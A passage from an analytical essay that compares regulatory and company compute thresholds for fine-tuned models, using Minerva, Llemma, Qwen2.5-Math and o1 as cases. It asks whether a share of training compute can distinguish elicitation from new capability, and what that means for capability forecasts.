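Minerva 8B, with the largest share, would probably fall outside the rules for another reason. The Commission generally considers a language model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. PaLM 8B's original training and the added mathematical training together took about half that many.

Llemma also shows how much the percentage depends on which model is the baseline. Its 170 billion tokens are 7% of all the training behind Code Llama, whose own 500 billion tokens of code were 25% of Llama 2's training. Together, the two rounds are 33.5% of Llama 2's training, just over the threshold. If each modifier compares its training only with that of the model it received, three rounds of 30% can more than double the original compute without anyone becoming a provider.

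If a modifier neither knows the original compute nor can estimate it, the Commission instead uses a fixed limit of a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk. Applying the lower limit, 3.3 × 10^22, to the table nearly reverses the ranking given by the relative limit, because a fixed limit picks out large models rather than long training. Minerva 62B, Minerva 540B and both Qwen2.5-Math models exceed this fixed limit, while Minerva 8B does not.

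### Other places to draw the line

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose a lower limit. They estimate that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant improvement of about 2% once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute, and recommend counting it towards regulatory thresholds when it exceeds 15%. They worry that a developer could train a model to just below a threshold, then do the rest of the training as fine-tuning. They wrote the proposal for a US executive order that is no longer in force.

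They also put Minerva's further training at under 10% of the original in every case, but by token count it was 21% for Minerva 8B and 14% for Minerva 62B, two of the three sizes. The 8B model would exceed their limit, and the 62B model would fall just short of it.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model already above 10^26 operations would have created a new regulated model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Even the continued pretraining of Qwen2.5-Math 72B took about a seventieth of those 3 × 10^25 operations.

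AI companies have used a different measure for deciding when to test a model again. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more operations. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase. Both companies have since revised these documents, but under the original limits, whether Minerva 540B would have been due for new tests depends on the measure. Its training took 1.03 times as much raw compute as PaLM 540B's, which is below both limits. If the compute-equivalent gain stands in for effective compute, Minerva's gain of over 67 times on MATH far exceeds both limits, and its gain of about 5 times on GSM8K passes Anthropic's limit but not Google DeepMind's.

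| Line | Limit | Models in the table that exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, main test | a third of the original compute | none |
| European Commission, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 operations | Minerva 62B and 540B, both Qwen2.5-Math models |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | 15% of the original compute | Minerva 8B |
| Senate Bill 1047 | 3 × 10^25 operations | none |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times the effective compute | Minerva, on either test |
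| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times the effective compute | Minerva, on MATH but not GSM8K |

Both companies also planned tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning, however little compute it took. According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time. This safety margin also affects how elicitation shows up in the tests. A model that already succeeds in one try out of ten passes, so training that only makes it more reliable hardly changes the result, but training that raises its success rate from almost zero to 10% changes it a lot.

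### Whether a share of compute can mark a new capability

One practical reason to use a share is that a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it begins, and an auditor can check the figure afterwards. Measuring what a model could already do, by contrast, takes thousands of samples per problem and people to read them. A share also treats models of different sizes alike. As the European Commission points out, training a large model on a given text takes more compute than training a small one on it, so under a fixed limit, the same modification would count as bigger in the larger model.

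How much a model can learn also depends on the amount of training. A run of 500 billion tokens can include a great deal of new mathematics, far more than the little that fits in a few thousand examples. In the experiment by Biderman and colleagues, Llama 2 was still improving on school word problems after 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages.

But those 20 billion tokens were only 1% of Llama 2's original training. If the model learned something new from them, it did so at a thirtieth of the Commission's limit. The 480,000 worked solutions that took Llama 2 past the lowest human score were a smaller share still, about 0.007% of its original training for each pass. That figure excludes the computation GPT-4 Turbo used to write the solutions. It also does not help determine whether they taught Llama 2 new methods, which is uncertain.

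The three Minerva models provide the clearest evidence against using a share to draw the line. They trained on the same mixture of text, and the one with the smallest share gained the most. Among the six models with a known gain, those with shares of 2% and 21% both gained about 13 points, while those with shares of 3.3% and 12.5% both gained about 24.

A share also doesn't reflect what the text contains. In DeepSeek's experiments on a small model, the general-text run used more than twice as much compute as the mathematics run, but only the mathematics run clearly raised the MATH score.

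Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. An Epoch AI newsletter article, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model trained to reason at length. GPT-4o scored 50% on the hardest MATH problems and o1 scored 95%, though the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o, and o1 also uses more compute on each answer. Still, a limit set at a third of the original training compute would have missed one of the largest improvements of its time.

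The article nevertheless favours keeping compute as one measure among several, because the most capable models will probably still come from the largest training budgets. It suggests using compute to choose which models to examine more closely, and tests to find out what they can do. It is reasonable to use a modification's share of compute in the same way. A share above a third is large enough to justify testing, whatever the modification's effect, but a share of 3% doesn't show that the training only elicited abilities the model already had.

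Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider a more direct approach in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre. A tester would compare the original and modified models' capability profiles, or their answers to the same questions. Where such tests are impractical, the tester would use compute and the amount of training data instead. In a comparison of capabilities, Minerva 540B would look very different from PaLM 540B, since it solved nearly four times as many MATH problems.

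A test of behaviour would also detect a change in a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on random rewards, although random rewards cannot teach mathematics. Such a test detects both elicitation and new capability but doesn't distinguish between them. That may be an advantage for a regulator, because a dangerous answer is just as dangerous if the original model could have produced it once in a thousand tries. But measuring how much was left to elicit still requires sampling the original model.

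### What the label changes for forecasts

In the spring of 2022, a forecaster could have used the scores of PaLM's three sizes to predict when a model would match the lowest human score on MATH, 40%. At 4 points per tenfold increase in compute, getting there from PaLM 540B's 8.8% would take almost eight tenfold increases, or about 60 million times that model's training compute. Google's Minerva passed 40% that June with majority voting and 3.3% more training than PaLM 540B. A forecast based only on scores and compute would have failed whether Minerva's gain was elicitation or new capability, but which one it was affects what the forecaster should expect next.

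If a gain is elicitation, the model already had ability that its published score did not show. Someone can bring out that ability quickly and cheaply, and with an open model it need not be the original developer. But the ability is limited. After a rough correction for lucky guesses, Llama 2 7B could soundly solve an estimated 36% to 53% of MATH problems within 256 samples. Within that budget, elicitation alone might have taken it past the student who scored 40%, but not past the one who scored 65%. Further progress would depend on better base models.

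The original model sets no such ceiling on new capability, but gaining it takes suitable text and enough training to absorb that text. If the gains are new capability, a forecaster would watch the supply of mathematical text, including text written by other models, and how much of it developers use. The first release of a good corpus could cause a jump. Later gains should slow as the easily found pages run out, which happened when DeepSeek repeatedly searched the web.

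The compute-equivalent gain can be converted roughly into years of ordinary growth in pretraining compute, which Epoch AI puts at four to five times a year. At 4.5 times a year, a gain of 67 equals 2.8 years of growth, and a gain of 5 equals about one. A forecaster who overlooks an opportunity like Minerva's could therefore be off by nearly three years on MATH, but only about one on school word problems. The forecaster should count such a gain once, whether it is called elicitation or new capability. A separate mathematical stage can add less when general pretraining already includes the mathematics, as it seems to have done for Qwen2.

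The same caution applies to fast growth in a new kind of training. Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months. If it started below 10% of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase could bring it level with pretraining, and a second could make it ten times as large. Soon after that, it could grow only as fast as developers' total budgets. A forecaster who assumed the early gains would continue at the same pace would therefore be assuming more compute than any developer had.

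For a benchmark that models have not yet passed, the most useful check is to give the newest base model many attempts at each problem and read the solutions that reach the right answer. If many of those solutions are sound, a forecaster should expect the score to rise soon, even if training budgets show little sign of it. If few are sound, the score could still rise quickly, but that would probably take new training data or a stronger base model.
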